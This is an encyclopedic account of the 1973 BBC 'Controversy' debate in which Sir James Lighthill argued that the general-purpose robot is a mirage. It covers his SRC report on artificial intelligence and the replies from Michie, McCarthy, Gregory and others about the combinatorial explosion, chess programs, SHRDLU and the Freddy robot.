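# The 1973 BBC Lighthill debate: "The General-Purpose Robot Is a Mirage"

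## How the debate came about and what was broadcast

In 1973 the BBC filmed a debate about artificial intelligence (AI) at the Royal Institution in London and showed it in the television series *Controversy*. The programme's title, "The General-Purpose Robot Is a Mirage", was the thesis of its main speaker, Sir James Lighthill. A general-purpose robot meant a machine that could do a wide range of the things people do. Lighthill was a mathematician who worked mostly on the motion of fluids and was Lucasian Professor at Cambridge. Three scientists opposed him. Donald Michie was professor of machine intelligence at Edinburgh. John McCarthy, who had named the field in the 1950s, directed the Artificial Intelligence Laboratory at Stanford. Richard Gregory, a psychologist who studied perception, ran the Brain and Perception Laboratory at Bristol. Sir George Porter, the chemist who directed the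 Royal Institution, chaired the debate, and members of an invited audience joined in after the speeches.

*Controversy* ran from 1971 to 1975. Cole (2017), a historian of the Royal Institution, counts 29 programmes of 50 to 90 minutes each. One speaker put a contentious thesis to a panel of opponents, usually four to six, and to an audience in the Institution's lecture theatre. A panel of three was small but not unique. In *Two sides to the truth*, the critic Clive James reviewed a BBC2 edition in which a professor defended his views on education against three others.

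In July 1972 Lighthill finished a report on AI for the Science Research Council (SRC), then the main public funder of university science in Britain. The SRC published it early in 1973. The television debate was about that report, which most of the audience had not read.

### The commission

Lighthill (1972) explained in the first paragraph of *Artificial Intelligence* that the SRC was receiving more and more applications for AI research from mathematics, engineering and biology. Its Engineering Board and Science Board each had specialist committees that could judge part of this work, but the SRC's chairman, the physicist Brian Flowers, wanted someone to look at the whole. He chose Lighthill, who came from outside the field and had experience of interdisciplinary research. Lighthill agreed on the understanding that he would describe how AI looked to a lay person after two months of reading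 and asking questions. He called the result a "highly personal view".

Money for equipment was part of the background. British AI groups wanted the DEC-10, an American computer that most researchers in the United States used. An overview attached to a web copy of the published volume, *Lighthill Report*, attributes the pressure for it to Edinburgh. Bushell, an archivist at the Royal Society, says both Edinburgh and Sussex, the two main British centres, were pushing for expensive American hardware. He adds that the SRC worried British AI was not delivering the results its researchers had promised.

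The historian Jon Agar went through Lighthill's and Michie's papers to find out how independent the report was. In *What is science for?* (2020), he concludes that the SRC gave Lighthill preliminary guidance on the direction the report should take. The correspondence he cites begins with a letter from Flowers on 20 September 1971, ten months before the report's date. The SRC also supplied a list of people to consult, and those Agar names from it were all at British institutions. In February 1972 Lighthill wrote to Alan Cook, a professor who was about to leave Edinburgh for Cambridge. Agar suspects that Cook briefed Lighthill particularly frankly on Edinburgh because he was leaving, but nobody recorded their conversation.

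Lighthill later claimed expenses for 39 whole days at £12.60 a day, a total of £491.40. That is just under eight five-day weeks, so his "two months" was accurate. In the 1980s Michie was still complaining that Lighthill had been unqualified, hasty and unwilling to consult experts widely, especially experts abroad. The last complaint is hard to support fully, because Lighthill thanked 51 people whose published work, letters or conversation he had drawn on, including McCarthy, Marvin Minsky of MIT and several other Americans. All three of his opponents at the Royal Institution were among the 51.

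Agar puts more weight on Lighthill's lifelong principle that the best research stays close to practical problems than on any steer from the SRC, which would not by itself explain the report's conclusions. Much in Lighthill's career supports this. He had run the Royal Aircraft Establishment, the government's aircraft research centre. Before that, in 1952, he published the paper that founded the study of noise made by moving air. According to an obituary that Agar cites, he held it back for sixteen months to rewrite it for engine designers. He told other mathematicians that a school of applied mathematics could succeed only if some of its members kept in close touch with the places where people used the work. In 1966 he also sat on a panel reviewing Culham, Britain's nuclear fusion laboratory, and signed a minority report with Frank Jones, an electronics industry manager who shared his enthusiasm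 for applied science.

These two explanations are compatible. A funding body that already has doubts about a field can ask for an independent opinion from someone whose general outlook it knows, without dictating anything. The letters do not establish whether Flowers reasoned this way.

Agar notes a difficulty with his own account in a footnote, which is that Michie's projects were not remote from practice. The sociologist James Fleck described them as large team efforts with goals that could be linked to industry, and Michie helped to launch a company to sell software for POP-2, a programming language his department had developed. A reviewer who wanted useful research might have counted that in Michie's favour. Agar asks whether Lighthill knew about it, ignored it or set it aside, and leaves the question open.

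### Categories A, B and C

Lighthill organised the report around three kinds of work, which he sorted by the researchers' long-term motives and labelled with letters.

Category A is advanced automation, which aims to replace people with machines for specific purposes in industry, defence, mathematics or science. One of Lighthill's examples is a machine that reads printed characters, an area where he thought progress had been good. Anyone can tell whether such a machine succeeds, because it has a definite job and can be compared with other ways of doing it.

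Category C is computer-based study of the central nervous system, covering both psychology and the biology of the brain. A researcher might build a computer model of a network of nerve cells to test a hypothesis about how the cerebellar cortex works. Researchers judge such a model by comparing it with experimental data, much as they would a computer model in physics or chemistry.

Category B troubled Lighthill most. The B stood for both "bridge" and "building robots". He used "robot" in an unusual sense, to mean an automatic device that mimics some range of human functions without trying to replace people in any useful activity. By this definition, a welding machine in a car factory is not a robot. His examples include a machine with an eye and a hand that stacks coloured blocks on a table top, a task nobody needs done. Researchers, as he understood them, justified such work by saying it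 could contribute to the other two categories. General lessons about automatic devices might help automation engineers, and a device that mimics a human skill might help psychologists form a theory of that skill.

Most of the report's argument depends on this scheme. Lighthill thought that category A belonged naturally with computer science and control engineering, and category C with neurobiology and psychology. Work in both deals with pattern recognition, language and learning, but he warned that the shared words exaggerate the overlap, because getting a machine to recognise a pattern for a practical purpose may be quite unlike finding out how a brain does it. He wrote that if there were only A and C, they would be distinct enough for "completely separate treatment" in research support and in the organisation of departments. The case for a single field called AI therefore depended on the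 bridge between them. He argued that the bridge had failed, mainly because of the combinatorial explosion, the exponential growth in the number of possibilities a program must consider as its problem gets larger.

By this reasoning, the SRC could assign automation to the engineers and brain models to the biologists, and did not need a policy for AI at all. The reasoning was much more threatening to a department like Edinburgh's, which had brought people from both fields together.

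Stuart Sutherland, professor of experimental psychology at Sussex, thought that Lighthill's definition of B had decided the matter in advance. In a reply published with the *Lighthill Report*, he kept the three letters but had B stand for "basic research". This work had its own aim, he said, which was to investigate what mechanisms could produce intelligent behaviour and find the general principles behind them, whether or not the mechanisms were economical or used by any animal. He also argued that ideas had mostly passed from B to A and C rather than the reverse, citing list-processing languages (programming languages for handling symbols), which researchers in B had developed and others had adopted. If Sutherland's definition is right, cutting B removes the core of the subject and leaves A and C with fewer ideas to apply. Lighthill gave reasons to doubt that B was a good bridge, but Sutherland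 was right that he gave none to doubt that the study of intelligent mechanisms could be a science in its own right.

Lighthill's scheme also resembles one that Michie had drawn in a survey of British computing research, which he delivered to the SRC in the mid-1960s. Michie drew the field as a dumbbell, with advanced computer science and automation at one end, computer-based research on the nervous system at the other, and a bridge with a question mark on it between them. Agar thinks the resemblance is so close that Lighthill must have taken his scheme from Michie's, directly or at second hand. That may be a little too strong, since the division is a fairly natural one, but the SRC had Michie's survey in its files and the wording is very similar. Michie had drawn the bridge as a channel of communication, while Lighthill used it to argue that the two ends should separate.

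### Edinburgh and the written replies

Lighthill noted near the end of the published report that he had removed "all specific comments on British research work". Readers in 1973 therefore got a general argument about AI around the world, though people in the field knew that much of the trouble was in one department in Scotland.

Michie had become director of Edinburgh's Department of Machine Intelligence and Perception in 1966. Gregory and Christopher Longuet-Higgins joined him from Cambridge the next year. Longuet-Higgins was a theoretical chemist who had become interested in how the brain stores and retrieves information. According to Bushell, he thought of AI as a tool for understanding the mind and saw little point in pursuing it for its own sake. Gregory chaired the department and did much of its routine administration. When he left for Bristol in 1970, his colleagues, who were already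 competing for computer time, fell out over who should take on these duties. The disputes became bad enough that the university considered moving Longuet-Higgins's group into a separate department. Fleck found that other departments with heavy teaching loads also resented the unit for doing so much research and attracting so much publicity.

In a November 1982 letter to John Kingman, who then chaired the SRC's successor body, Lighthill claimed that difficulties at Edinburgh had caused Gregory and Longuet-Higgins to leave. In Bushell's account, Gregory's departure made the friction worse, but both accounts may be true. Lighthill also claimed that his report had helped AI at Edinburgh to flourish, because it created an atmosphere in which the university could make new arrangements "while Michie moved to the sidelines". The letter is weak evidence about his intentions in 1972, since by 1982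 he had a reputation to defend, but it suggests that he was not sorry about the effect on Michie. Gregory argued on Michie's side at the Royal Institution.

The SRC discussed the report in September 1972 and decided to publish it with four replies. Sutherland opposed Lighthill's verdict on category B. Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist, basically agreed with Lighthill. Longuet-Higgins also agreed, and his only reservation was that Lighthill cared too much about the brain's hardware and too little about its software. He coined the term "cognitive science" in this reply. Michie firmly opposed Lighthill and asked for more money so that British researchers could have adequate computers. Longuet-Higgins and Michie, who took opposite sides, were Edinburgh's two most prominent figures in the subject, and the SRC funded them both.

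The two sides had been arguing for months before the BBC filmed the debate. Before the argument became public, somebody sent Michie the first thirty-five pages of what Flowers had submitted to the SRC. By August 1972 Michie had written a response titled "On first looking into Lighthill's 'Artificial Intelligence'", and in February 1973 he made his case in *New Scientist*. Americans joined in too. Nils Nilsson of the Stanford Research Institute and ten others wrote to Flowers on 16 May 1973, and Nilsson's colleague Charles Rosen did the same on 1 June.

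### The dates and the editing

The date of the debate is uncertain. It is widely given as 9 May 1973. *BBC TV*, the AIAI, University of Edinburgh page that hosts the film, gives June 1973, without a day and without making clear whether this is the date of the recording or the broadcast. The page's dates are not fully reliable, since it also mentions a request that Michie made in June 2017, ten years after his death. McCarthy's notes for his speech, *Outline of Debate Presentation* (1973), are in a computer file dated 22 June 1973.

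A recording on 9 May and a broadcast in June would fit the first two, but McCarthy is unlikely to have been drafting his speech six weeks after giving it. The stamp on the file may only show when he last saved it, in which case he could have written the notes earlier. Or the recording may have taken place in late June or afterwards, which would make 9 May wrong. Only a BBC record of the recording and the transmission could reconcile these dates, though the year, 1973, is secure.

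The film is an edited version of the debate at the Royal Institution. McCarthy (1974), one of the participants, watched the tapes and wrote to the producer, Dominic Flessati, that the editing was fair, that the tape represented what people had said, and that the cuts were on the whole an improvement, even for a scientific audience. The letter is headed 3 January 1973, but he presumably typed the old year by mistake, since the file is dated 3 January 1974 and the letter ends with wishes for a happy new year. McCarthy was relying partly on memory, but his approval is some evidence that the editing was fair, because he had opposed the report in the debate and had expected a producer's interests to differ from a scientist's.

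McCarthy had one "minor grumble" about the editing. During the debate, Lighthill had remarked that his own subject, hydrodynamics, was also to some extent played out. McCarthy answered with a dig, to the effect that he did not identify the field of AI with his own career. The BBC kept the dig but cut Lighthill's remark, so viewers heard a puzzling comment about McCarthy's career. McCarthy regretted the cut because scientists who knew more about physics than about AI could have judged Lighthill's pessimism about AI against his pessimism about his own field. The remark could also be taken as a sign that Lighthill had no special prejudice against AI. The broadcast also left out a scene with some glasses of water, which McCarthy had thought was funny.

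## Lighthill's argument against the general-purpose robot

Lighthill based his argument on mathematics and a survey of what AI programs had achieved by 1972. As a program's knowledge grows, the number of possibilities it must consider grows much faster, and this growth soon exceeds any gain from a faster computer. Programs therefore succeed only when people give them detailed knowledge of one kind of problem, which is little help with any other kind. He concluded that the field's successes had brought a general-purpose robot no closer.

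These steps come from his July 1972 report. In its programme listing for the broadcast, *Professor Sir James Lighthill argues that The General-Purpose Robot is a Mirage*, the BBC described him as "very pessimistic" about using computers, "even the very largest", to give robots anything like human intelligence.

### The combinatorial explosion

Lighthill singled out one general cause of AI's disappointments, researchers' failure to recognise the implications of the combinatorial explosion. He defined it in terms of a knowledge base, the store of facts and rules that a program draws on. The program has to group these facts and rules in various ways, and the number of possible groupings rises sharply as the store grows. For example, a program can pick 161,700 different sets of three from 100 facts and about 166 million from 1,000 facts, so ten times the knowledge gives about a thousand times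 as many combinations. If the program can combine any number of facts at once, each new fact doubles the total.

Possibilities also multiply as a program looks further ahead, even if its knowledge stays fixed. Sutherland described this growth in his reply to Lighthill, which the SRC printed in the *Lighthill 1973 Report*. If a program has n alternatives at each step and looks r steps ahead, it has n^r paths to consider.

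Chess is the standard example. A player has about 35 legal moves in a typical position, so looking 8 moves ahead (counting each side's moves) gives 35^8, or about 2.25 trillion, lines of play. Doubling a computer's speed extends the search by only about 0.2 of a move in the same time, since log 2 / log 35 is 0.195. Looking one move further requires a computer 35 times as fast, or just over five doublings of speed. Lighthill did not work through such figures, but they illustrate his claim that the combinatorial explosion had defeated theorem-proving programs by "rapidly cancelling out any advantages from increase in computer power".

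A program can use alpha-beta pruning to avoid examining all 2.25 trillion lines. Michie, in his reply to Lighthill, listed it among the methods that AI researchers had developed. Suppose a program has found that one of its moves leads to an even game. It then finds that the opponent can answer a second move by winning its queen. It can reject the second move without examining the opponent's other replies, because the move is already worse than the first one. If the program always examines the best moves first, alpha-beta cuts the 8-move search to about 3 million positions (2 × 35^4 − 1) without changing the answer. Even then, the work grows exponentially. Each extra move multiplies it by about 6 on average instead of 35, so the program can look at most about twice as far ahead for the same effort.

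McCarthy, in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* (1974), complained that Lighthill treated the combinatorial explosion as a fairly recent discovery, when AI researchers had recognised it from the beginning. He admitted that some people had been briefly over-optimistic about general methods for theorem proving. Sutherland also said that the field had known about the problem for years, and added that AI would be a dull subject if computers could behave intelligently just by running huge searches. Both sides therefore agreed that undirected search would fail, but disagreed about whether researchers could find general ways of directing it.

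### Heuristics and human knowledge

A device that directs a search is usually called a heuristic. Needham, who mostly sided with Lighthill, gave the plainest definition in the *Lighthill 1973 Report*: heuristics avoid excessive searching by acting on guesses about where to look, which usually lead to something sensible but cannot be proved correct. One of his examples was "To proceed from Cambridge to Edinburgh, go first to London." A traveller who follows this rule can ignore most of the railway map but will occasionally miss a better route.

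Lighthill used the word "heuristic" differently. He wrote that a heuristic program stores and uses a large amount of knowledge from human experience with the type of problem it is solving. His example was a program that looks for a path through a network of points, which he said needs a stored human estimate of how near each point is to the goal. Since the useful knowledge came from people, he thought the growing reliance on heuristics was "a serious setback to more extreme versions" of AI philosophy.

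McCarthy called this usage of "heuristic" non-standard, and said that the word usually meant a device for reducing the combinatorial explosion. Lighthill's definition includes human help, whereas a heuristic in McCarthy's sense could in principle come from anywhere, including the program itself. Lighthill still had good evidence that people supplied the heuristics of 1972, so his observation about existing programs holds. But his definition does not show that later programs would need the same help.

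Lighthill's best example of a successful program was Heuristic DENDRAL, which worked out the structure of chemical compounds. It took data from a mass spectrometer, an instrument that breaks molecules up and measures the masses of the pieces, and listed the possible structures in order of plausibility. He credited its success to an extremely careful study of how chemical structures relate to mass spectra. A program for another subject would need its own careful study.

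Lighthill also compared AI with conventional engineering. Smith's Aviation had used classical control technology to build an automatic landing system that satisfied regulators, who demanded a failure rate below one in ten million. McCarthy replied that radio signals guided this system to a straight runway that was guaranteed to be clear. He said a machine would need AI to find an unprepared dirt strip by sight and land on it when there might be cows or potholes. His example is a good reason to want more general machines, but it does not show that anyone could build them. McCarthy said that driving a car in an uncontrolled environment was harder still, and that AI techniques were "not nearly ready" for a full solution.

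In Lighthill's argument, knowledge both causes the combinatorial explosion and limits it. Both can be true because some knowledge gives a program more options and some lets it ignore others. Learning that a piece can move in a new way adds lines to a chess search, while learning to look at captures first can remove many of them. Whether a large knowledge base cripples a program therefore depends on how well the program can use part of its knowledge to control the rest.

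Needham asked whether any general principles govern the use of heuristics, a related question that Lighthill had said little about. He pointed to one, a theorem by Peter Hart, Nils Nilsson and Bertram Raphael about searching for paths. If a program's estimates of the remaining distance meet certain conditions, such as never being too high, the theorem guarantees that one way of using them will find the shortest path without unnecessary searching. The theorem applies to the kind of program Lighthill had used as his example, whatever the network represents. But somebody still has to supply the estimates, and Needham doubted that there were many more such principles to find.

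Lighthill's argument from the success of specialised programs to the failure of general ones therefore also assumes that programs will not learn to find their own heuristics. He had some evidence for this. He reported that researchers did not consider learning programs applicable to chess, and that programs that learned to recognise words from different speakers looked feasible only for tiny vocabularies. Sutherland conceded that nobody yet knew how to make a program create its own heuristics. But he denied that anyone could prove the problem insoluble, and he called Lighthill's doubts about large knowledge bases "almost an act of faith". McCarthy thought that programs could acquire knowledge for themselves only after researchers had found better ways of representing it in a computer. The assumption about learning was the weakest point in Lighthill's argument, because he had shown that learning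 worked badly in 1972 but had given no reason why that should continue.

### The dispute about chess

Lighthill thought chess was a fair test of the grander predictions about AI. A computer calculates several orders of magnitude faster than a person, but chess has so many positions that speed alone does not guarantee a win. Computer manufacturers had also put considerable resources into chess programs, because beating a strong player would help sell their machines. After 25 years, the best programs played at what he called "experienced amateur" standard, like county club players in England, and masters beat them easily.

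He then argued that even this modest success belonged mainly to the programmers. A chess program looks a few moves ahead and scores the positions it reaches with an evaluation function, a formula that weights many features of a position. People had built the formula entirely from human knowledge and skill. In Lighthill's view the intelligence was theirs, and the computer contributed speed, reliability and obedience.

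McCarthy thought this was a mistake about how chess programs work. In his notes for the debate, *Outline of Debate Presentation*, he called it "Lighthill's goof on chess" and wrote that programs lose because they look at the wrong variations, rather than because they misjudge the position at the end of a variation. In his review, he added that the first chess programmers had also assumed that the evaluation function mattered most. Experiments showed that how a program chose which lines to examine was even more important, and newer programs often had simpler evaluation functions than older ones.

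Suppose a program examines only the 7 most plausible moves in each position instead of all 35. Looking 8 moves ahead then means examining about 5.8 million lines (7^8) instead of 2.25 trillion (35^8). But if the best move is not among the 7, the program will never consider it, even with a perfect evaluation function. Alpha-beta pruning does not have this risk, because it discards only lines that cannot affect the result.

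McCarthy knew more about chess programs than Lighthill did, and his correction also supported his view that researchers learn about problem solving by experiment. But it weakens Lighthill's general point less than McCarthy suggested. People had written the rules for choosing lines too, so the programs still depended on human knowledge. McCarthy himself expected that master-level play would need more than better search. Programs would also have to recognise patterns that correspond to "chess ideas" and break a position into smaller problems. He had bet £250 that programs would improve on amateur standard by 1978, and said he would be disappointed but not extremely surprised to lose.

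### Hand-eye machines and Winograd's program

The machines that came closest to the popular idea of a robot had a camera and a mechanical hand. Lighthill reported that they used a discouraging amount of computer time to distinguish everyday objects with very different shapes, even against a fairly plain background. Coordinating the camera and the hand was also a formidable engineering problem, even though the aim was only to match roughly what an octopus can learn. He wrote that reports from the world's centres for this work were "all disenchanting" and that there seemed to be negligible hope of approaching human levels.

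Sutherland replied that a visit to MIT would soon dispel the impression of disenchantment. He also defended the machines as experiments. When a person types in a description of a scene, the person has already done most of the work of seeing it. Researchers can find out what that work involves only by building a machine that takes its input from the real world. Doing so had shown them how messy most images are. A program that first finds all the lines in a picture, then the regions and then the solid objects will go wrong, because it misses some real edges and finds others that are not there. To avoid this, a program has to use knowledge of possible objects at every stage.

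Sutherland's account fits Lighthill's claim that programs need a great deal of knowledge. It also suggests that the combinatorial explosion was only part of the trouble with these machines, since noisy images and awkward machinery would have caused problems anyway. The hand-eye projects are good evidence that progress was slow, but weaker evidence for Lighthill's explanation.

Terry Winograd's program at MIT, now known as SHRDLU, was the hardest case for Lighthill. Winograd described it in a PhD thesis that came out less than two years before Lighthill finished his report. A user typed English sentences about coloured blocks on a simulated table top. The program carried out commands to stack them, queried commands that were impossible or ambiguous, and answered questions about where the blocks were or had been. Lighthill admitted that the thesis had persuaded some disappointed researchers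 that AI was a coherent field. He praised its originality and writing, and devoted a postscript to it.

He then argued that the program would not scale up. Winograd had needed a large computer and very sophisticated programming, which were "just sufficient to make slow conversation possible" about the blocks. The small world also made the English easier to interpret. For example, "put the blue pyramid on the block in the box" could refer to a pyramid already on the block or to a block already in the box. With only a few objects, a program can check which reading fits, and Lighthill noted that Winograd's material was restricted enough for the program to do this by classical theorem proving. A wider world would have far more facts to check and more ways to combine them, and he expected the combinatorial explosion to oppose such an extension "violently".

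Sutherland objected most to Lighthill's remark, about Winograd's program, that one swallow does not make a summer. Winograd had built on about ten years of earlier research, including PLANNER, a programming language developed mainly by Carl Hewitt at MIT. Newer languages were already improving on the tools he had used. In one of them, CONNIVER, a program could choose its next procedure based on why the previous one had failed. This is a fair answer to the suggestion that Winograd's program was a fluke, but it does not show that the method would work outside a world of blocks. Lighthill had identified a real obstacle, though he could not know that nobody would overcome it.

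Winograd's success was also awkward for Lighthill's classification. Agar describes the program as successful category B work that Lighthill thought would be best developed further through category C. Lighthill thought the thesis had contributed most to the psychology of language. He may have been right, but if so, research in B had given C something valuable, as a bridge was supposed to do.

### His verdicts on particular tasks

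Lighthill also judged several practical tasks. These verdicts are more specific than his general argument and easier to check.

| Task | The position in 1972, according to Lighthill | What he expected or advised |
|---|---|---|
| Reading handwriting | Even printed characters had been surprisingly difficult | Handwriting "appears completely out of reach" |
| Recognising speech | Programs coped only with a very limited vocabulary, and large spending on ordinary speech had been "wholly wasted" | Learning from more and more speakers looked feasible only for a tiny vocabulary, such as the ten digits |
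| Translating languages | Enormous sums had produced very little useful result | The prospects were poor for programs versatile enough to be commercially valuable |
| Proving theorems | The explosion had defeated methods based on mathematical logic | Researchers should observe in far more detail how mathematicians actually prove theorems |
| Teaching in natural language | Even a very small knowledge base needed a very large computer | The 1970s were the wrong decade to begin |

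He based his assessment of machine translation partly on a 1966 review by the US National Academy of Sciences, and said that nothing since had weakened its conclusion. He was more hopeful about automating factory assembly, which he thought might be one of the most promising areas. The Japanese government had recently announced a £40 million programme for it.

### Three claims about the future

Three separate claims are easily confused. Lighthill predicted that general systems would not arrive in the 20th century. He also predicted that category B would wither and AI would split up within 25 years. The BBC, in the programme's title, called the general-purpose robot a mirage.

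Lighthill said that students of the subject had generally concluded that it was unrealistic to expect "highly generalised systems that can handle a large knowledge base effectively" by learning or organising themselves before the end of the 20th century. He plainly shared this view. He contrasted it with letters from unnamed "able and respected scientists", who had suggested that an all-purpose intelligence with knowledge on a human scale was possible in the 1980s, and that machines might exceed human intelligence by 2000. The BBC's listing also mentioned past predictions that robots would compete with people over a wide range of activities by 2000.

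Lighthill's forecast of a split concerned institutions as well as technology. He expected research in A and C to make substantial progress and form closer links with its fields of application. Category B would continue to disappoint people, lose prestige and eventually lose funding. Some robot projects would join A and others C, until the split in AI amounted "practically to fission". His 25-year forecast, counted from July 1972, ran to 1997. He was advising a funding body, and he acknowledged that its decisions could strongly influence the field's future in Britain. A later loss of British funding would be poor evidence that he had foreseen the course of the science, because his own report might have helped cause it.

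"Mirage" is a much stronger word than any Lighthill used for the goal in his report. There he wrote that a general-purpose program "seems as remote as ever", which left open the possibility that someone might eventually build one. He also refused to speculate about anything after 2000, because he thought it too uncertain to mention or to base research decisions on.

The title of the broadcast had no such time limit, so in public Lighthill endorsed a thesis that went further than his report. The BBC's listing had no time limit either, although being very pessimistic about something falls short of calling it impossible. McCarthy (1974) recalled in his letter to the producer that Lighthill had said hydrodynamics was "also" partly played out, which implies that Lighthill had said much the same about AI. But a field can be played out for the time being and still have an achievable goal. The title,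 the listing and McCarthy's letter therefore do not establish that Lighthill thought a general-purpose robot impossible in principle.

Lighthill's argument from the combinatorial explosion would not have shown that the general-purpose robot was a mirage anyway. McCarthy argued that the processes used to solve a problem depend more on the kind of problem than on the solver, so that chess seems to require looking ahead "whether the apparatus is made of neurons or transistors". People face the same explosion as computers, yet they play chess, talk and stack blocks without examining trillions of possibilities. Lighthill would have needed a reason why no computer could do whatever brains do to avoid the explosion. He came closest in the report, where he remarked that the brain's powers of self-organisation "may actually be unattainable through ingenious software developments". He connected this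 with evidence that the nervous system uses specialised hardware, but did not develop it into an argument.

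## What Michie, McCarthy and Gregory answered

McCarthy thought AI was a science in its own right, and that Lighthill had judged it only by what it did for engineers and biologists. As part of this reply, he said that chess seems to require looking ahead, for brains and computers alike. Michie defended the robots his group had built at Edinburgh, which Gregory's ideas about perception had helped to shape. The three made a good case for continuing the research, but had much less evidence that anyone could soon build a general-purpose robot.

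### McCarthy's science of problem solving

In his *Outline of Debate Presentation*, McCarthy defined AI as the study of intellectual mechanisms, independently of their applications and of how brains carry them out. His list of mechanisms included tree search, induction, learning, and ways of representing information about scenes, motion and states of mind. This study has no place in Lighthill's scheme because it aims at neither a useful machine (category A) nor a model of the brain (category C), and Lighthill valued category B only for what it contributed to the other two. McCarthy complained that Lighthill had not recognised the idea of such a science "even as a proposition to be refuted". To answer Lighthill, he thought it should be enough to show that these mechanisms raised real questions and that experiments could help settle them.

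Michie (1973), in his *Nature* article *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, used Robin Popplestone's simple "blind hand" problem to explain what a robot has to know. The robot cannot see or feel, and its world has two places, "here" and "there". It can go to either place, let go of whatever it holds, or pick up an object at random from where it is. Everything at "here" is red, and the robot must get a red object to "there". The plan is to let go, go to "here", pick something up and go to "there". The robot lets go first because it can pick something up only with an empty hand.

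A program can find this plan by logical deduction, but people must first write down facts that seem too obvious to mention, such as that an object cannot be in both places at once. They must also write "frame axioms", which state what each action leaves unchanged. For example, letting go of an object does not move the other objects. Michie reported that frame axioms made automatic deduction intractable even in this tiny world. McCarthy and Patrick Hayes had already separated two requirements: a program needs enough facts for the solution to follow from them, and it needs a practical way to find that solution. The logical version of the blind hand problem met only the first.

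This problem is real, although neither a factory engineer nor a brain scientist would have needed to pose it. In his review of the Lighthill report, McCarthy explained that he expected such work to apply widely because animals, people and machines all deal with a world in which objects move and actions have partly known effects. The world therefore determines much of what a problem solver needs, whatever the solver is made of.

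This view also explains why AI researchers spent so much time on games and coloured blocks. In his outline, McCarthy quoted a Soviet scientist's remark that chess is the drosophila of AI, and asked whether Lighthill would advocate doing genetics on elephants. Geneticists study the fruit fly *Drosophila* because it is small and breeds quickly. The comparison is a good answer to the complaint that nobody needs a machine to stack blocks, but genetics on flies was worth doing because the results also held for other animals. Lighthill doubted that results from chess or blocks would carry over, and McCarthy could not yet point to many that had.

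McCarthy's outline is a plan and does not prove what he said at the Royal Institution. According to *Lecture 9*, course notes that draw on the recording, he did tell the audience that his field lay outside Lighthill's categories. He also said that he had invented the term "artificial intelligence" while trying to raise money for a 1956 summer study "aimed at the long term goal of achieving human-level intelligence".

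That description is more ambitious than the one in his outline. A science of intellectual mechanisms can succeed gradually, as researchers learn from each experiment, but when the goal is human-level intelligence, people will ask how much closer the field has come, as Lighthill did. McCarthy planned to answer that the goal might take a long time, and that 25 years was too soon to call the field a failure.

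### What McCarthy conceded

McCarthy's outline had a section on "legitimate beefs against AI". His main complaint was that too many researchers were satisfied to make a computer do something no machine had done before, without designing the experiment to reveal anything about intellectual mechanisms. In his review he called this the "look ma, no hands" disease. His example was a newsletter that printed the scores of a computer chess tournament as if the programs were human players whose inner workings nobody could examine. He wanted to know why a program had missed the right move, what kind of position had caused the mistake, and how a later program might recognise it.

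This admission was serious because McCarthy's defence depended on experiments that produced knowledge. If most researchers did not design their experiments to do this, much of the work Lighthill criticised was also poor science by McCarthy's standard.

He also criticised researchers who announced a general scheme of intelligent behaviour that would work on any problem once given the relevant knowledge. His examples were the General Problem Solver (GPS), developed by Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw, and the programming language PLANNER. Confidence in each had led to published predictions that computers would reach certain levels of performance by certain times. McCarthy thought that one such scheme would most likely prove adequate eventually, but he asked inventors to express their hopes "in a more guarded form". Coefficient Giving's *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*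 quotes an unguarded claim from a 1957 talk by Simon, who said that machines that think, learn and create already existed.

McCarthy conceded some points on Lighthill's own test, which was what AI had done for other fields. He described its contribution to practical applications as significant but "mostly peripheral" to AI's central ideas. Researchers had created the programming language LISP for AI, for instance, but the ideas that spread from it could have been developed without AI in mind. He considered the contributions to the biology of the brain small and mostly negative, since they showed that some proposed mechanisms would not work. He claimed more for psychology, saying that AI had encouraged psychologists to explain behaviour by complex internal data structures, which behaviourists had ruled out because nobody could observe them directly.

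In *Comments on JMC's Comments on Lighthill* (1974), a colleague told McCarthy that a draft of his review was much too defensive. The file bears the initials ALS, so the colleague was probably Arthur Samuel, author of a famous draughts program. He advised McCarthy to admit Lighthill's valid points, define the field in his own way, and avoid arguing where AI was weakest. The finished review does begin by setting out AI's own aims, though McCarthy still spent several pages arguing about Lighthill's examples. Overall, he judged that AI had been "only moderately successful", with solid progress perhaps faster than in most social sciences and slower than in many physical sciences.

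### Michie and Freddy

In *Lecture 9*'s summary, Michie replied on air that people should come and see his robots, which performed decently. The best known was Freddy, which had television cameras, a mechanical hand and a movable table. By 1973 it could put together a toy car from a heap of parts.

To prepare the robot, a person spent an hour or two showing the camera each part in different positions, and the program built up descriptions of how the part looked. Somebody then spent a day or two programming the movements for the assembly. The robot then separated the parts from the heap, recognised them with an overhead camera, set them out and fitted them together by feel. The same system could assemble something else if it was given new parts and instructions.

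Freddy was therefore more general than a machine built for one product. It also learned the appearance of a part from examples, so nobody had to describe the part by hand. But a person still had to work out how the pieces of each new product went together. This fits Lighthill's claim that programs succeed when people give them detailed knowledge of a task. Freddy was good evidence that researchers could reuse one set of methods for several assembly jobs, but it did little to show that a robot could work out an unfamiliar job for itself.

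Michie argued that such modest feats took so much work because they are much harder than people think. An amateur chess player can see that a grandmaster's game has depth, but no human is an amateur at moving around a room or fitting objects together. Everyone has practised these skills for most of their waking life and has forgotten learning them, so every man is, in Michie's words, "a Grandmaster at these tasks". The argument explains the slow progress that Lighthill found disenchanting, but it also gives a reason to expect progress to stay slow.

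Michie (1990), in *Lighthill 17 years on*, used Freddy mainly to defend the bridge between computing and psychology. Harry Barrow, a trained psychologist, was central to the project, and James Howe and Stephen Salter had come from the psychology department at Cambridge. Michie concluded that Freddy succeeded because of the mixture of disciplines that Lighthill thought was its flaw. He also recalled that Lighthill asked to see the robot when he visited Edinburgh in 1972, but did not want anyone to operate it or the project leaders to explain it. Michie was an opponent writing 18 years later, but if his account is accurate, Lighthill missed an easy chance to test his opinion of hand-eye machines.

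### Gregory on perception and knowledge

Gregory's contribution to this argument is clearest in his work with the Edinburgh group. In a 1971 paper that Michie quotes, the robot's builders credited Gregory with much of their original motivation and cited his dictum that "the cheapest store of information about the real world is the real world itself". A robot that has to find a cup can look for it again, so it does not need a complete, constantly updated description of the room.

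The builders also took from Gregory an emphasis on internal models. Gregory thought of perceptions as hypotheses. The image in an eye could come from many arrangements of objects, so the brain has to use what it already knows to choose a likely one. A line drawing of a cube, for example, can seem to flip between two orientations, though nothing on the page changes. A robot with a camera has the same problem, so it needs enough stored knowledge to interpret what it sees and decide where to look next. It doesn't need to store the remaining details, because it can look again when it needs them.

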